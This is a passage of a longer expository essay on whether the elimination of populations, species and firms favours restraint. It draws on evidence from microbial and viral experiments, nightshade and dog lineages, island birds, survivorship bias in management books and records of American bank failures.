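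Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg chose the four cases as illustrations and say that only a careful meta-analysis could show how common the pattern is. More than half of the crayfish populations had not collapsed. To show that elimination favours restraint, researchers would also need to know whether the populations that collapsed had higher attack rates than those that lasted, and none of the four cases provides that comparison.

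These invasions do show that restraint depends on the surroundings. An attack rate that is sustainable in a species' native range may be ruinous elsewhere. Lionfish hunt so well partly because their prey do not notice them. A biologist who had studied a species only in its native range might call it restrained and misjudge what it would do on a new reef.

The other evidence is less direct. Fisheries scientists compare the number of young fish that mature each year in an unfished stock with the number after fishing has cut the stock to a fifth of its size. Estimates of the second number often cluster around 80% of the first. A limit on reproductive capacity like the one in the model would explain this clustering, which nobody had explained satisfactorily. Planktonic animals in the open sea seem to catch barely enough to live on, and freshwater water fleas, which tend to have more food, clear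 it from the water about ten times more slowly for their size than similar marine animals do. We would expect this if the animals were prudent, but the cause could run the other way. In the simplest predator–prey equations, any consumer that persists eats its food down to the minimum it can live on, however aggressive it is. Food may also be more plentiful in fresh water partly because the animals there clear it slowly.

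### Evolving towards extinction

A population commits evolutionary suicide when it evolves, through advantage to individuals, a trait that makes the whole population die out. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2018), in *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat*, give a simple model. Bacteria live in a stirred vessel with a steady inflow of fresh food and an equal outflow. They can use the food only after an enzyme has digested it. Cooperators put a fraction q of what they absorb into growth and the rest into making the enzyme, while cheaters put everything into growth. If F is the growth rate that the digested food allows and D is the rate at which the outflow removes cells, the net growth rates are:

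- cooperators: qF − D
- cheaters: F − D

Since q is less than 1, the cooperators' share of the population can only fall. In one simulation q was 0.8, and the cooperators began nearly seven times as numerous as the cheaters. The cooperators peaked early and crashed. The cheaters kept growing for a while, then crashed because too few cooperators remained to make the enzyme. Schuster and colleagues proved that both groups crash whenever there are any cheaters at the start. Without cheaters, cooperators can survive indefinitely if they start with a little enzyme or digested food.

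The cheaters in this model fail to contribute, which differs slightly from eating too much, but the conflict is the same as with the ten grazing animals. A cheater always grows faster than a cooperator, even while the population is collapsing. The collapse leaves no restrained survivors, because there was only one vessel and everything in it died.

Predators can evolve to extinction even when no individual cheats. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, modelled a predator whose young compete for food with a smaller species that the adults eat. A body suited to the diet of one life stage was less suited to that of the other. Selection kept favouring specialisation for one stage until the population crossed a threshold and died out. It could not recover because the other stage was too poorly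 adapted. If the adults also ate their own young, selection could stop at a compromise between the two diets, and the predator survived without more specialised populations having to die out first.

Nguyen and Vural (2021) used mathematics to study how whole communities of species adapt to one another in *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*. They describe self-inflicted extinction as rare, but supported by some empirical evidence as well as theory.

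Some of the clearest experiments use *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When it starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into spores and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes cheating strains, which make few spores on their own but, in a mixed group, make proportionally more than the cooperators do.

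Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheating strains with normal ones and put them through several cycles of starvation, spore formation, germination and regrowth. In some mixtures the cheaters persisted, and in others the whole population died out. In the rest, the cheaters destroyed themselves while the normal strain survived, which is the only one of the three outcomes that leaves a more cooperative population.

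In a later experiment, Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, starved nine natural strains from distant places in all 36 possible pairs. Each strain could make spores on its own. But in most pairs, the two strains harmed each other and the total number of spores fell, sometimes so far that the population died out. Strains that cooperate well with their own kind can still ruin a population they share with another strain.

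Cooperators can also evolve defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a study of cooperation in *Myxococcus*, describes an experiment in which cooperators long exploited by cheaters evolved into a strain that suppresses the cheaters, probably with a chemical. As with the village guards who protect a common pasture, the restraint then comes from others keeping the cheaters in check, not from the cheaters' own tendency to hold back.

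### Viruses in 192 wells

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) tested whether how far parasites can travel affects how heavily they exploit their hosts. They put *E. coli* bacteria and T4, a virus that bursts the cells it infects, in 192 small wells on two laboratory plates. They repeatedly transferred samples to fresh plates, each time moving some material between wells. In one treatment, material could move only to neighbouring wells, and in another, to any well.

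As summarised in the follow-up study *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, local migration favoured viruses that were less infectious and less deadly, while unrestricted migration favoured viruses that entered and left their hosts quickly. These fast viruses were better competitors, but they produced fewer offspring overall because they soon killed off the bacteria around them. The follow-up study traced their speed to mutations at a single genetic locus, which were more common under unrestricted migration.

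A fast virus beats a slow one in the same well because it uses up the bacteria first. Its descendants then have to find living bacteria elsewhere. If they can reach only neighbouring wells, they often arrive where their relatives have already killed all the bacteria, but if they can reach any well, they keep finding fresh bacteria or slower viruses that they can outcompete. A slow virus lets the bacteria multiply before it kills them, so it produces more offspring in the long run, as long as no fast virus arrives. Whether restraint is favoured therefore depends on which viruses reach the next living bacteria, not on local elimination alone.

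Theory mostly agrees with the experiment. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the models and found a consensus that parasites evolve to be milder where movement is restricted and more harmful where populations are well connected. A harmful parasite quickly infects all the hosts around it, and if those hosts seldom travel, it runs out of new ones to infect.

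### Where elimination favours restraint, and where it favours greed

*Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (Hermsen 2022) shows how restraint can spread through a population that starts without any. In the simulation, an organism can give up part of its own reproduction to help others nearby. As mutations introduce helpers, the organisms form colonies. Non-helpers become more common inside every colony until it dies out, but colonies with more helpers divide more often, and their offspring replace the colonies that died. In terms of the Price equation, selection within colonies reduces helping, selection between colonies increases it, and the average level of helping settles where the two effects balance.

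This happened only when the organisms moved little and competed over a clearly longer distance than they helped. In the standard version, competition reached four times as far as help. Even then, no colony was permanently safe, and helping survived because new colonies kept replacing decayed ones. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* states a similar condition for engineered viruses: new separate groups must form often enough that selfish mutants do not have time to invade.

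Natural selection favours heavier exploitation where food is plentiful and rivals mix freely. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes experimental epidemics of another virus of bacteria, phage lambda, in well-mixed vessels. More virulent strains gained early on, while there were many uninfected bacteria, and strains that stayed latent in their hosts gained later, as infection became common. A researcher who sampled only the late epidemic might have thought the virus restrained. In the model in *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence*, pathogens also evolve to be more harmful when local host populations differ in how much the hosts move, how fast they breed, how many the habitat can support or how quickly they lose immunity. Real populations usually differ in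 at least some of these ways, so models that treat local populations as identical may predict too much restraint.

Elimination can also leave both types in place. In the model in *Stochastic microbial dispersal drives local extinction and global diversity*, the stronger of two viruses always takes over in a single isolated habitat but destabilises the population there. Across many connected habitats, the weaker virus can survive alongside it.

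Sometimes restraint evolves without any population dying out. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that look for places to breed, such as flies that lay eggs in fruit. In the simplest case, an animal can reproduce only if it has a site to itself. A population whose members began by settling anywhere evolved to settle only in empty sites, and it stopped overexploiting its resources. An animal that chose an occupied site reduced its own chance of reproducing, so competition between individuals was enough to favour restraint. In a few other versions of the model, the same kind of evolution drove the population extinct.

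This may also happen more slowly outside simple laboratory systems. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* reports that a virus in closed containers of compost microbes did not detectably evolve over 40 weeks, despite massive outbreaks. When the researchers allowed migration between containers, new variants spread and replaced the old ones.

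Joshi, who has modelled how harvesting and movement evolve together, calls consumers that take little and stay put "milkers" and those that take a lot and move on "killers". A parasite that has been mild for centuries in an isolated host population may be a milker only because killers there ran out of hosts. If a new road or shipping route connects that population to others, Kerr's experiment and most of the theory suggest strains taking more from their hosts will spread, however long the parasite has been mild.

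## Which traits has extinction removed from whole lineages?

The viruses in Kerr's wells and the crayfish in the Swedish lakes died out as local populations, while their species survived elsewhere. Extinction can also change how common a trait is by removing whole species. Biologists call it species selection when a trait becomes more common because species with it go extinct less often, or split into new species more often, than those without it.

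Jablonski (2017) explains in *Approaches to Macroevolution* that selection among species requires the same conditions as selection among individuals. Species must differ in a trait, the difference must affect how long they last or how often they split, and related species must resemble each other in that trait. Geographic range size meets these conditions, since closely related species tend to have ranges of similar size and widespread species survive better.

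Some biologists reserve the term "species selection" for traits like range size, which belong to a species and not to any individual. Body size and diet belong to individuals, but they can still affect how long a species lasts. The plant and dog traits discussed below also belong to individuals, so selection on them counts as species selection only in the broad sense.

Selection among species can work in the same direction as selection among individuals or against it. The second case is the relevant one for restraint. A trait spreads within a species because it benefits the individuals that have it, and the species then dies out sooner. Jablonski mentions three proposed examples: large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. The extreme form of this conflict between individual benefit and species survival is called evolutionary suicide.

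How common such a trait becomes depends on how often species acquire it and how fast the species that have it disappear. Individuals usually reproduce much faster than species split or die out, so a trait that makes extinction more likely can spread through one species after another before extinction removes many of them. Chance also matters more among species than among individuals, because most groups of related species are small. For example, a genus of four species can permanently lose a trait if the only species that has it lives in a valley that floods.

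### Nightshades that can fertilise themselves

Most flowering plants have both male and female organs, so a plant's pollen can land on its own pistil. Many species have a mechanism that stops this pollen from fertilising the plant. In the nightshade family, which includes potatoes, tomatoes and tobacco, the style, the stalk that pollen grows through, makes toxins that correspond to the plant's own variants of a certain gene. A pollen grain can't neutralise the toxin that matches its own variant, so the plant's own pollen fails. Botanists call plants with a working block self-incompatible and those without one self-compatible.

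Mutations often destroy a plant's block on self-fertilisation, and an individual that loses it may gain a lot. It can set seed with no partner nearby. It is both mother and father to its selfed seeds, and can still father seeds on other plants. *The Interaction between Selection, Demography and Selfing* adds that self-fertilisation weeds out harmful mutations more efficiently. Just under half of the known nightshade species still cannot fertilise themselves, according to UC San Diego's *Nightshades' Mating Habits Strike Uneasy Evolutionary Balance* (2010), despite these advantages and although a lineage that loses the block rarely if ever regains it.

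Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues (2010), in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility*, found that species with a working block on self-fertilisation diversify significantly faster than those without one. A group's diversification rate is its speciation rate minus its extinction rate. The researchers concluded that this advantage to the species offsets the short-term advantage to self-fertilising individuals.

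The researchers estimated extinction rates without a count of extinct nightshades. They used a family tree of living species, with the dates at which branches split, and a record of which species are self-compatible. Their model, BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction), has six rates: a speciation rate and an extinction rate for each type, self-compatible or not, and a rate of change from each type to the other. For any choice of rates, researchers can calculate how probable the observed tree is. They work back from the living species to the root in very small steps, allowing at each step for a change of type and for a split in which one of the two branches later died out and left no trace. The best estimates are the rates that make the observed tree most probable.

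The proportions of the two types are not enough to determine why one is rare, because its species may seldom split, often die out or readily turn into the other type. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2016) show that very different sets of rates can lead to the same mix of 20% and 80%. The branching dates provide the extra information needed to distinguish these sets of rates.

O'Meara and Beaulieu report that self-compatible species in the 2010 study had a negative diversification rate, meaning they died out faster than they split into new species. They still made up an estimated 57% of the species because self-incompatible species kept losing their block on self-fertilization.

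Harmon's textbook *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* gives figures from a similar analysis of 356 nightshade species, based on data that Goldberg and Boris Igić published in 2012. Harmon labels the two types only 0 and 1, but the results agree with the 2010 study if 0 means self-incompatible, which is the interpretation used in the table. The rates are events per species per unit of time on the tree.

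| | Self-incompatible | Self-compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Speciation | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Extinction | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Diversification (speciation minus extinction) | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Change to the other type | 0.29 | 0.05 |

On these estimates, self-compatible species split more often than self-incompatible ones but die out four times as often. The evidence for a difference in extinction is stronger than the evidence for a difference in speciation. A model in which only extinction depends on the type of species fits nearly as well as the full model, in which speciation does too. The full model fits better than a model with no effect by a fairly modest margin.

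The rates also indicate how much species selection changes the mix of the two types. If both types diversified equally fast, changes of type alone would eventually make about 85% of species self-compatible (0.29 divided by 0.34). With the estimated rates, the share settles at about 62%. Species selection therefore keeps self-incompatible species at about 38% of the family instead of about 15%. It does not come close to removing self-compatible species, because new ones keep arising.

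It is less certain why self-compatible species should die out sooner. *Mating system and speciation I* gives the usual argument, that selfing reduces a population's genetic diversity and so its ability to adapt. Another hypothesis is mutational meltdown, in which accumulating harmful mutations shrink the population, which makes further mutations accumulate faster. Selfing lineages of the fungus *Neurospora* do carry more harmful mutations and are less fit than outcrossing ones. The claim that selfing weeds out harmful mutations could still be true, since selfing may remove the worst ones quickly and let milder ones build up. Also, losing the block on self-fertilisation only makes selfing possible, and a self-compatible plant may still mate mostly with others.

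### What remained after 29 models

In 2015 Goldberg and Daniel Rabosky exposed a serious weakness in the method. They took family trees of real species and simulated a trait on them that had no effect on diversification, but BiSSE usually found an effect anyway. Real lineages speed up and slow down for many reasons, and a model that includes only one possible cause will tend to attribute the variation to it. When a trait has evolved only once, anything else that changed on the same branch could also explain the difference. This is less of a problem for nightshades, which have lost the block many times.

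In *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019) fitted 29 models to 651 of the family's roughly 3,000 species. Goldberg and Igić were on the team, so this test was tougher but not independent. The team considered two other explanations.

Chromosome number was one possible confounder. Some plants are polyploid, meaning that they have more than the usual two sets of chromosomes. When a nightshade's chromosomes double, its pollen can carry two variants of the gene that counters toxins in the style, the part of the flower that pollen must grow through. Together these variants neutralise the toxins of any style, including the plant's own, so doubling removes the block on self-fertilisation. The researchers found no convincing case of a natural self-incompatible polyploid population in the family. An apparent effect of self-compatibility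 might therefore have been an effect of polyploidy, or the other way round.

The second was a hidden factor. The model divides species into two unobserved classes, each with its own rates, without specifying what distinguishes them. Some lineages can therefore diversify faster for reasons unrelated to breeding.

The number of chromosome sets had little effect on how fast nightshades diversified. Earlier studies had found that plants with two sets diversify faster than polyploids, which have more. In the nightshades, this was mostly because all the self-incompatible species have two sets. Among self-compatible species, those with two sets and polyploids diversified at similar rates.

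The hidden factor mattered a great deal. The researchers compared models by the log probability of the data under each, and counted a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence.

| What affects diversification | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Breeding system only | −1309.1 |
| Hidden factor only | −1267.9 |
| Both, with equal rates of change between hidden classes | −1270.5 |
| Both, with unequal rates of change between hidden classes | −1247.7 |

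A model with only the hidden factor fits the tree far better than one with only the breeding system. Adding the breeding system to the hidden-factor model improves the fit by 20 points if lineages can move between the hidden classes at different rates in the two directions, but makes it slightly worse if the rates must be equal. The version with unequal rates fits much better, so it deserves more weight. But the case for the breeding system then depends partly on how the modellers describe a factor that nobody has identified.

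In the best-supported models, self-incompatible species still diversify faster than self-compatible ones, by a large margin in one hidden class and a smaller margin in the other. But self-compatible species in the faster class diversify at a positive rate, and faster than self-incompatible species in the slower class. Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues conclude that self-compatibility "may not be a 'dead end'" in combination with some other trait or process. Geography may be involved, since a mostly self-compatible group in Australasia seems to be diversifying rapidly. The hidden factor may also be several unrelated things, or partly a product of the method.

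So the original finding still holds as a tendency, but it no longer supports the idea that losing the block on self-fertilisation dooms a lineage. Evidence from other plants also supports the tendency. *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?* cites studies of at least four families in which self-compatible lineages had higher extinction rates and lower diversification. *Self-sterility in flowering plants* (Ferrer and Good, 2012) compared whole families and concluded that preventing self-fertilisation raises a family's diversification rate.

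The re-analysis also shows how ignoring extinction can distort a reconstruction of evolutionary history. A self-incompatible plant lineage can become a self-compatible polyploid in one step, by doubling its chromosomes, or in two, by losing self-incompatibility first and doubling its chromosomes later. If researchers consider only how often lineages change type, the two-step route seems to dominate over long periods. Once they include diversification, the one-step route dominates over any period, because too few of the lineages that take the first step multiply and go on to take the second.

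### Dogs that grew large and ate mostly meat

Unlike the nightshade family tree, the fossil record includes species that died out. The dog family arose in North America about 40 million years ago and produced more than 130 species there. Two of its three subfamilies are extinct, and the third includes all living dogs, wolves and foxes.

Van Valkenburgh, Wang and Damuth (2004), in *Cope's Rule, Hypercarnivory, and Extinction in North American Canids*, argued that natural selection led the two extinct subfamilies into trouble through a series of steps:

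1. Selection favours larger individuals, a tendency known as Cope's rule.
2. A large predator needs large prey. Natural History's *How Dogs Came to Run the World* puts the threshold at about 45 pounds (20 kg), above which a mammal on land can no longer get enough energy from insects and other small animals.
3. The species becomes hypercarnivorous, which means that meat makes up more than 70% of its diet. Its teeth specialise too. In the most extreme dogs, the grinding molars shrank or disappeared, and part of another tooth's grinding surface became a blade.
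4. The species is now more vulnerable to extinction, because it depends on one kind of food and its populations are sparse.

In both extinct subfamilies, species lasted less time as large size and hypercarnivory evolved. Lineages keep becoming more specialised and seldom reverse the trend, a pattern researchers call a macroevolutionary ratchet.

Two later studies changed this picture. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations* (2018) found that dog species with a mixed diet lasted longest, while those that ate the most or the least meat had shorter durations. The dogs that ate the least meat had ridged teeth resembling those of some hoofed animals. They were not overreaching predators, so the danger seems to have come from specialising, whether in meat or in plants.

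Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020), in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, directly tested the extinction risk of large hypercarnivores, the big dogs that ate mostly meat. (A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as a subfamily.) In two of the three dog subfamilies, specialisation seems to have limited how much large hypercarnivores diversified. Their species did not last as long as those of other dogs, but their extinction rates were mostly similar. Large hypercarnivores had clearly higher extinction rates only at the end of the last ice age, about 11,000 years ago, when human influence may have been a cause.

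If that is right, the dogs are weaker evidence of species selection than they seemed in 2004. Being large hypercarnivores may have endangered the subfamily as a whole, whose members had lost the teeth for any other diet, more than it endangered each species. Extinction also did not remove the trait from the dog family. Large hypercarnivores evolved again in the surviving subfamily, and grey wolves and African wild dogs are living examples.

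### How far these traits resemble overreach

Self-compatibility and large size resemble overreach because the individual gains at once and its lineage may suffer much later. But a self-fertilising plant doesn't take more soil, water or light than its neighbours, and the danger to its lineage is probably a loss of genetic variety. A large hunter comes closer to overreach because it needs more food, but the studies attribute its extinction risk to specialisation and sparse populations, and do not claim that it ate its prey to extinction.

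The opposite traits are even less like restraint. A self-incompatible plant's chemistry prevents it from fertilising itself, and a fox-sized dog that lives on mice and berries could never bring down a bison. Neither decides to hold back, and nothing in the studies suggests a disposition to do so.

The effect of newcomers does carry over: they keep a costly trait in the population however often extinction removes it. Self-incompatibility may also not be the cause of the advantage that self-incompatible plants have. These plants may have happened to live mostly on large continents, where species have room to spread. The 2019 models allow for such a cause but cannot be used to identify it.

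### Communities that have already lost their vulnerable species

Extinction can also make a whole community of species look tougher than it is. Some communities seem to withstand a threat such as hunting or a new predator better than others. In *Extinction filters and current resilience* (1996), the conservation biologist Andrew Balmford argued that earlier exposure to a similar threat may already have removed their vulnerable species. He called such past events extinction filters.

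Suppose an island has 40 species of birds, and 15 of them cannot survive alongside rats. Rats arrive and those 15 die out. When a second kind of rat arrives a century later, no more species disappear. The average bird species on this island is now hardier than on a rat-free island where 15 of 40 species are still at risk, even though no individual species has become hardier.

Real islands show a similar pattern. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2004), in *Avian Extinction and Mammalian Introductions on Oceanic Islands*, studied the birds of 220 islands. The more predatory mammal species had become established on an island after European colonisation, the more likely its bird species were to have disappeared. But the share of surviving bird species under threat was not significantly related to the number of predator species. They suggested that the most susceptible birds had already gone.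 If they had looked only at the surviving birds, they might have concluded that introduced predators do little harm.

Such a pattern could come from a filter, or from surviving species evolving defences over many generations of living with predators. Bones can help to distinguish the two explanations. If many species disappear from an island's deposits soon after rats first appear in them, elimination explains at least part of the pattern. If the same species persist but start to nest in safer places, the change happened within species.

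With either explanation, resilience to one threat is poor evidence of resilience to another. The birds of Guam, in the western Pacific, had lived alongside rats for centuries when the brown tree snake arrived around the end of the Second World War. Wiles, Bart and colleagues (2003) found in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* that the snake had severely affected 17 of the island's 18 native bird species. Counting introduced birds as well, 12 of the 25 resident species had probably stopped breeding on the main island. Along the roads where observers counted birds, declines of at least 90% took about nine years on average. The species most likely to persist were those that could nest and roost where the snakes were uncommon. Centuries of living with rats had evidently not given most of Guam's birds that ability.

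## Are long-lived firms restrained because the reckless ones failed?

A list of companies that have prospered for decades may mislead because it leaves out those that failed, just as the birds left on an island full of rats are only the ones that rats could not wipe out. Two well-known management books started from such lists, and both concluded that lasting companies are careful.

Arie de Geus, a former head of planning at Shell, based *The Living Company* (1997) on a study by Shell's planners. They looked for companies that were older than Shell, still important in their industry and still recognisably the same company, and examined 27 of them in detail. De Geus reported that these companies noticed changes around them, had a strong sense of identity, tolerated experiments at their margins and financed themselves conservatively. By this last trait he meant that they were frugal, didn't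 risk their capital without good reason and kept spare cash so they could take an opportunity without first persuading a lender.

In *Great by Choice* (2011), Jim Collins and Morten Hansen narrowed more than 20,000 companies to seven whose shares had beaten their industry's index at least tenfold over fifteen years or more. The seven included Intel and Southwest Airlines. Collins and Hansen found that such companies set a steady pace of growth, tried to keep it up in bad years and refused to exceed it in good ones. In their best-known example, more than a hundred cities asked Southwest for flights in 1996, and the airline added four.

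### What the two samples leave out

De Geus's sample of 27 companies includes none that died. If 90% of his companies were frugal, and 90% of the companies that died had been frugal too, frugality would not explain why his lasted. If only half of the companies that died had been frugal, frugality may have protected the survivors, but companies in general would be less frugal than his sample suggests. We can't tell from his evidence which of these is true.

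Managers learn from the companies they can see, which are mostly survivors, and books and the business press narrow the sample further by focusing on the successful ones. Jerker Denrell called this the undersampling of failure in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He showed that risky practices can seem to improve performance among survivors even if they make no difference to performance in the full population.

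The same losses can produce both this finding and de Geus's, even though the two seem opposed. Take 100 cautious firms that each earn 5% on their capital, and 100 bold ones, half of which earn 25% while the other half lose 15%. Both groups average 5%. If every firm that loses more than 10% closes, 100 cautious firms and 50 bold ones remain. Two-thirds of the survivors are cautious, so someone who studies lasting firms will find mostly caution and overestimate how cautious firms are in general. But the surviving bold firms earn five times as much as the cautious ones, so someone who studies the most profitable firms will find that they took risks and overestimate how well boldness pays.

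Collins and Hansen were less exposed to this problem than de Geus because they matched each of their seven companies with a rival that had similar opportunities and did worse. One of these rivals, Pacific Southwest Airlines, disappeared in a takeover. Denrell's bias also makes their finding of discipline more surprising than the same finding among companies that merely lasted, because a sample of the most extreme successes should contain many lucky gamblers.

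The weakness is in how they found the discipline. If a trait has nothing to do with success, the chance that the winner has it and the loser doesn't in all seven pairs is at most 1 in 128. But researchers who check a hundred such traits should expect up to one to pass by luck. Judgements of a company's character also tend to follow its results. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people call essentially the same behaviour visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. Steady growth is itself partly a result. A company may aim to grow 20% a year and miss that target because a competitor cut prices, and its record will then look undisciplined.

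### A record that includes the failures

To test whether recklessness removes firms, researchers need failed firms' financial accounts from before they failed. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Failing Banks*, assembled such accounts for American banks from 1863 to 2024. The data up to 1941 cover only national banks, which held between about 45% and 80% of the banking market, while the data from 1959 cover all commercial banks. The 2025 working-paper version counts 37,361 banks, of which 5,120 failed. About 3,700 banks appear twice because they operated in both periods.

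Banks failed often enough to change the mix of those that remained. Of the national banks that existed between 1863 and 1934, 19% failed, as did 13% of commercial banks between 1935 and 2023.

A typical failing bank's assets grew by 34% after inflation between the tenth and the third year before failure, then shrank over the last two years. Most of the growth was in loans, not in cash or securities. In the data since 1959, lending against property grew most, while credit-card and consumer lending hardly grew. In the five years before failure, bad loans rose by 10 percentage points as a share of all loans, and the bank's capital fell by 8 percentage points as a share of its assets. Over the decade the bank also came to rely more on what Correia and colleagues call noncore funding, such as fixed-term deposits and loans from other institutions. This funding costs more than ordinary current accounts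 and is more readily withdrawn.

This fits the idea that overreach comes before failure, but 34% over seven years is only a little over 4% a year, and the average bank in the modern data grew by nearly 5% a year after inflation. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 34% covers both periods and the boom was considerably larger in the modern one. Still, a rise in the assets of failing banks might only mean that many banks fail at the end of a general boom. An earlier draft of *Failing Banks* (2023) makes this point and then compares banks with their peers.

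### Most fast-growing banks do not fail

Failed banks had generally grown fast, but most fast-growing banks did not fail. In the 2023 draft, Correia and colleagues sorted banks into fifths by asset growth over the past three years. The chance of failing five years later was 0.65% for the fastest-growing fifth, which was still small but almost three times the 0.24% for the middle fifth.

Within one year, the slowest-growing banks failed most often, at a rate of 0.82%, against 0.16% for the middle fifth and 0.30% for the fastest. Many of the slowest growers were probably already in decline, and some may have grown fast a few years earlier. A researcher who looked only one year ahead might conclude that growing slowly is the dangerous policy.

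In the 2025 version's data since 1959, about 1.5% of banks failed within five years. The risk was 0.80 percentage points higher for banks in the fastest-growing fifth than for banks in the middle fifth that were equally solvent and relied equally on noncore funding. If the fifths were alike in everything except growth, the risk would be about 2.0% for the fastest and 1.2% for the middle. Out of 10,000 banks, about 40 of the 2,000 fast growers would then fail within five years, along with about 110 of the other 8,000. So roughly 98% of fast growers would survive, and nearly three-quarters of the failures would come from outside the fastest fifth.

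At that rate, elimination would work very slowly. In the earlier example of a thousand units, a gap of eight percentage points between the hazards raised the restrained share from 50% to 85% in twenty periods. A five-year risk of 2.0% against 1.2% is a gap of about 0.16 percentage points a year. If firms never changed type and no new ones entered, the same rise would take about a thousand years. That estimate is probably too high, because fast growth can cause bad loans and costly funding, and the regression understates the effect of growth by holding them constant. But even if the 0.65% and 0.24% from the 2023 draft applied every year, the rise would take about four hundred years.

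Fast growth is only a rough sign of overreach. A bank with plenty of capital may grow quickly and safely, perhaps because its town is growing, while another may ruin itself without growing by lending everything to one developer. Few banks also stay in the fastest-growing fifth for decades, so a bank that was reckless in every respect throughout its life might face a much higher risk of failure than these figures suggest. But the figures do rule out the idea that fast growth by itself causes so many failures that old banks must be the ones that avoided it.

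In the older data, fast growth had no clear effect on failure. Correia and colleagues offer several reasons why booms before failure later became larger. National banks once operated from a single location, faced limits on lending against property, and had less access to the kinds of funding that can finance rapid expansion. Many banks of the 1880s grew modestly because they lacked the opportunity to grow faster, so we can infer little from their record about what they would have done with that opportunity.

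### Failure is predictable, but weak banks often survive

Elimination can favour restraint only if failure depends on what banks do and not just on luck, and the record shows fairly clearly that it does. Correia and colleagues tried to predict failures from a few items in published accounts (measures of losses and capital, reliance on noncore funding, and growth), together with the bank's age and the state of the economy. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bank that later failed as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that did not. Guessing would score 50%.

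| | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for failure within one year | 86% | 95% |
| The same, using only data available at the time | 85% | 95% |
| AUC for failure within five years, using only data available at the time | 78% | 81% |
| Failing banks caught if 10% of the others are wrongly flagged | 67% | 92% |

Although these scores are high, most banks with bad accounts survive the next three years. In the modern data, about 34 in 10,000 banks fail in the following year. A forecaster who caught 92% of them would correctly flag 31 banks, but would also flag nearly 1,000 that survive the year, so only about 3% of the flagged banks would fail. Even a bank among the worst 5% for both losses and noncore funding had only a 27% chance of failing within three years.

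A bank's accounts also predict failure best shortly before it happens, when they already show losses. Those losses may be due to reckless lending or to a drought. Up to 1928, government examiners recorded a cause for most failures of national banks. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the most common causes were poor local economic conditions, losses and fraud. A bank can avoid fraud and limit its losses, but a country bank confined to one location could do little about a bad harvest, so some of the banks that failed were unlucky rather than reckless.

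The evidence for reckless conduct is better in later periods. The review cites a study of 171 banks that failed between 1979 and 1987, which attributed most of the failures to poor management that led to weak loan policies, excessive risk-taking and insider abuse. The study found that economic decline often made these problems worse but was seldom the only cause. The review also notes that the Bank of the United States (1930), Franklin National (1974), Continental Illinois (1984) and Washington Mutual (2008) each expanded their lending rapidly before becoming the largest bank failure in American history up to that time. These four are poor evidence about banks in general, because a bank has to grow a great deal before it can become the largest failure in history, and the list leaves out large banks that grew just as fast and are still open.

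Elimination would also favour restraint less if reckless banks regularly brought down careful ones. In theory, a bank run can destroy a sound bank because depositors rush to withdraw their money when they expect others to do the same. Runs were common before deposit insurance, but banks that failed after a run had accounts about as weak as those of banks that failed without one. Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks account for 8% of failures before 1934 if failure destroys none of a bank's value, and for 22% if it destroys a fifth. Most of the banks that failed seem to have been insolvent already. The Great Depression is a partial exception, because more banks failed then than expected from their accounts, and contagion may have been one reason.

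Correia and colleagues studied whether runs or losses cause banks to fail, but did not examine how restrained the surviving banks are. A researcher could use similar records to study that too, by applying the Price equation to each bank's capital and lending policy. The results would apply to banks, which rely on borrowed money more than most companies do. Debt was probably less dangerous for the manufacturers and trading houses in de Geus's sample.

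Earlier studies cited in *Failing Banks* found that young banks are more likely to fail than old ones. This pattern could arise because reckless banks fail early or because banks learn restraint as they age. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a study that follows the same banks over time.

### The same banks in 1998 and 2008

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz made such a comparison in *This Time Is the Same* (2012). In the summer of 1998, Russia defaulted on its debts and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed. Many bank shares fell sharply, but most banks survived. The banks that suffered most should have done relatively well in the crisis of 2007–2008 if the scare had taught them to be careful, but should have suffered again if their losses came from a lasting way of doing business.

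A bank's share performance in the 1998 crisis helped to predict its performance in the crisis a decade later, about as much as the amount it had borrowed before the second crisis did. The banks that did badly both times tended to have more debt, rely more on short-term funding and have grown faster. The result did not depend on the same chief executive being in charge both times.

The last finding suggests that differences between banks persist even when chief executives change, long enough for failure to remove the more reckless banks. The differences may lie in the kind of customer a bank serves, its pay schemes or its lending habits.

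The study leaves open whether banks learned from 1998, because it compares them with one another. If all of them had become more careful by the same amount, the same ones would still have done worst. Share prices are also only indirect evidence of how a bank behaved. The finding does count against the idea that the most endangered banks reform the most. It also shows that elimination can be slow, since banks with a risky way of doing business survived one crisis and continued with it for another nine years.

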